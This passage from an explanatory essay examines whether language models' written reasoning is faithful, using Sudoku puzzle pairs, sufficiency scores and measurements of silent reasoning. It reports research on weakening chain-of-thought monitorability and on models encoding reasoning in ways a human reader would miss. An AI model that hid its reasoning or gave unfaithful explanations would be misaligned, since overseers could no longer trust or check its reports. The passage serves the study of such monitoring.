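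That choice should favour the model, since it interprets its own words, but the explanations were still generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly correlated with the model's size, its accuracy or the uncertainty of its answers. *Sufficiency is Relative*, an earlier abstract of the same work, reported no correlation. Where both applied, SCSuff agreed with tests that vary a particular feature. The researchers could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal activity.

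The weak link with size is compatible with the correlation of 0.87 in the study of edits, because the two findings concern different abilities. A model has to identify only one thing that matters to change its own answer, but it has to mention everything that matters to give a sufficient explanation. Larger models could well get better at changing their answers without getting better at giving sufficient explanations.

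A low score also doesn't always mean that an explanation is misleading. People who explain a Sudoku step to someone looking at the same grid leave out most of the grid, because the other person can see it. A fairer test for puzzles would hold the rules fixed and vary only the digits and candidates that the explanation doesn't mention. This would show whether the cited facts are enough to determine what the model would write, while the solver check described earlier shows whether they prove the digit.

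### When the model cannot solve the puzzle silently

Some reasoning arguably must be visible. An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before writing the next one. If a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model that solves a problem only when it writes out steps must have relied on the text for part of the work.

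The argument depends on how much a model can do without writing out its steps, and that limit has risen quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models AISI tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these tests, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

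Models will probably keep getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without writing when the underlying text predictor has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. Better text prediction is a basic aim of training, so developers would have to give up something valuable to stop this trend.

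These findings don't refute the argument, but they shrink the set of problems it covers. The 40-minute figure is a poor guide to which Sudokus are still in that set, because human solving time doesn't transfer well between kinds of task. The average times in Pelánek's data were well below 40 minutes, so applying the figure to Sudoku would leave few puzzles. But the arithmetic puzzles that were hard for people were easy for models, and GPT-5.2 failed most of Waugh's ordinary Sudokus even with extended reasoning. Researchers would have to measure the limit on Sudoku itself, and again for every new model.

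A simple version of that measurement has three conditions, in which the model gives the finished grid immediately, writes digits one at a time without reasons, or writes whatever it likes. If it solves 30, 65 and 80 puzzles out of 100 in those conditions, then at least 50 of the 80 are puzzles it failed when it had to give the grid immediately. But the reasons account for at most a modest part of the improvement, since writing digits alone raised the score to 65. This is a realistic possibility, because Shah and colleagues' network solved most of its puzzles by writing digits in a good order with no reasons.

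Researchers could make the same measurement for single techniques. They would pick a cell that requires a naked pair and ask the model for its digit with no written reasoning. If the model is nearly always right, it can leave naked pairs out of its trace and still get the digit, so we learn little from a missing pair. If the model does no better than chance on cells that require a forcing chain, but one of its traces fills such a cell without showing a chain, the digit probably came from a guess, memory or some other route.

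Even necessary text can be hard to interpret. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in ways a human reader would miss. Wang and colleagues found that training by reward and on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, as one would expect if models write more when they need to.

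### Pairs of puzzles that differ in one clue

Technique rankings could make these tests more precise. The design proposed here uses two puzzles that differ in one clue, chosen so that the technique a model cites works in only one of them. In a related test on ordinary questions, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. This happened without any planted hints, although reasoning models did better than others.

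The 4×4 grid from the first section is an example small enough to check by hand. The model has to find the digit in r2c3 and give a reason.

| Puzzle | Givens | 1 in r2c3 a hidden single at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 in r1c1, 2 in r2c4, 4 in r3c3, 3 in r4c2 | Yes |
| Changed | The same, but with the 2 in r1c4 | No |
| Control | The same, but with the 3 in r4c1 | Yes |

Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and r2c3 is 1 in every puzzle. In the original, r2c4 is filled, so r2c3 is the only cell in row 2 that can hold a 1 (a hidden single). In the changed puzzle, r2c4 is empty and could also hold a 1, so the solver needs another step first. More than one step works. Placing the 3 in r1c3 leaves 1 as the only candidate in r2c3, while placing the 1 in r4c4 rules 1 out of r2c4 and makes the 1 in r2c3 a hidden single. The control also moves one clue but keeps the hidden single.

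Suppose a model answers 1 on the original and cites the hidden single in row 2. Its response to the changed puzzle could mean several things:

| Answer | Reason given | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A valid one, such as that 3 goes in r1c3, which leaves only 1 | Both explanations are valid, and may or may not be faithful |
| 1 | The same hidden single, with no other step before it | The reason is false here, so something else may have produced both answers |
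| 3 | Any | The model may have needed the hidden single, provided it solves the control |

The case with the repeated reason has another possible cause. The model may have misread the grid, treated r2c4 as full, and actually used the hidden single. The explanation would then be faithful but invalid. Asking the model what r2c4 contains would help distinguish the two causes.

A wrong answer on the changed puzzle is the best evidence that the original explanation was faithful. A model that gets everything right could be using any method, and current models would probably get these small grids right, so a serious test needs harder techniques. In the worked row, suppose that r8c2 is a given 8 and is the only reason r5c2 can't be 8. Changing r8c2 to a 3 gives r5c2 the candidates {2, 7, 8} and leaves the rest of the row unchanged. This removes the naked pair, the hidden triple, the hidden pair and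 the contradiction from trying the 2.

A program would have to search for full puzzles like this, check that each version has one solution, and compute the level each one requires. The most useful pairs would be those where the original needs only a naked pair and the changed version needs something much harder, such as a forcing chain. The ranking identifies the puzzles on which losing the technique should reduce performance.

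The results should then be split by what the model cited on the original. With invented figures, they might look like this:

| Technique cited on the original | Correct on control | Correct on changed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Naked pair | 88% | 55% |
| Search | 87% | 83% |

A pattern like this would be good evidence that the model's explanations are at least partly accurate about how it solves puzzles. If accuracy fell equally in both rows, the changed puzzles would just be harder, regardless of the model's explanation. If it fell in neither, the model would not need the naked pair, even when its explanation cites one. The two rows should cover the same puzzles, because otherwise differences between the puzzles could explain the result. One way to do this is to compare models that tend to cite different techniques.

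Chance can also affect the results. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input on different runs, and that even small changes in spacing or punctuation can affect its output. The control puzzle accounts for some of this variation, and repeated runs account for more. With 200 puzzles in each group and accuracy around 70%, a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

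Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations match its inner workings. In the worked row, the naked pair and the trial of the 2 depend on the same candidates in r5c1 and r5c2, and the changed clue removes both. A model that always tried the 2 and then described a naked pair would therefore produce the same results as one that used the pair.
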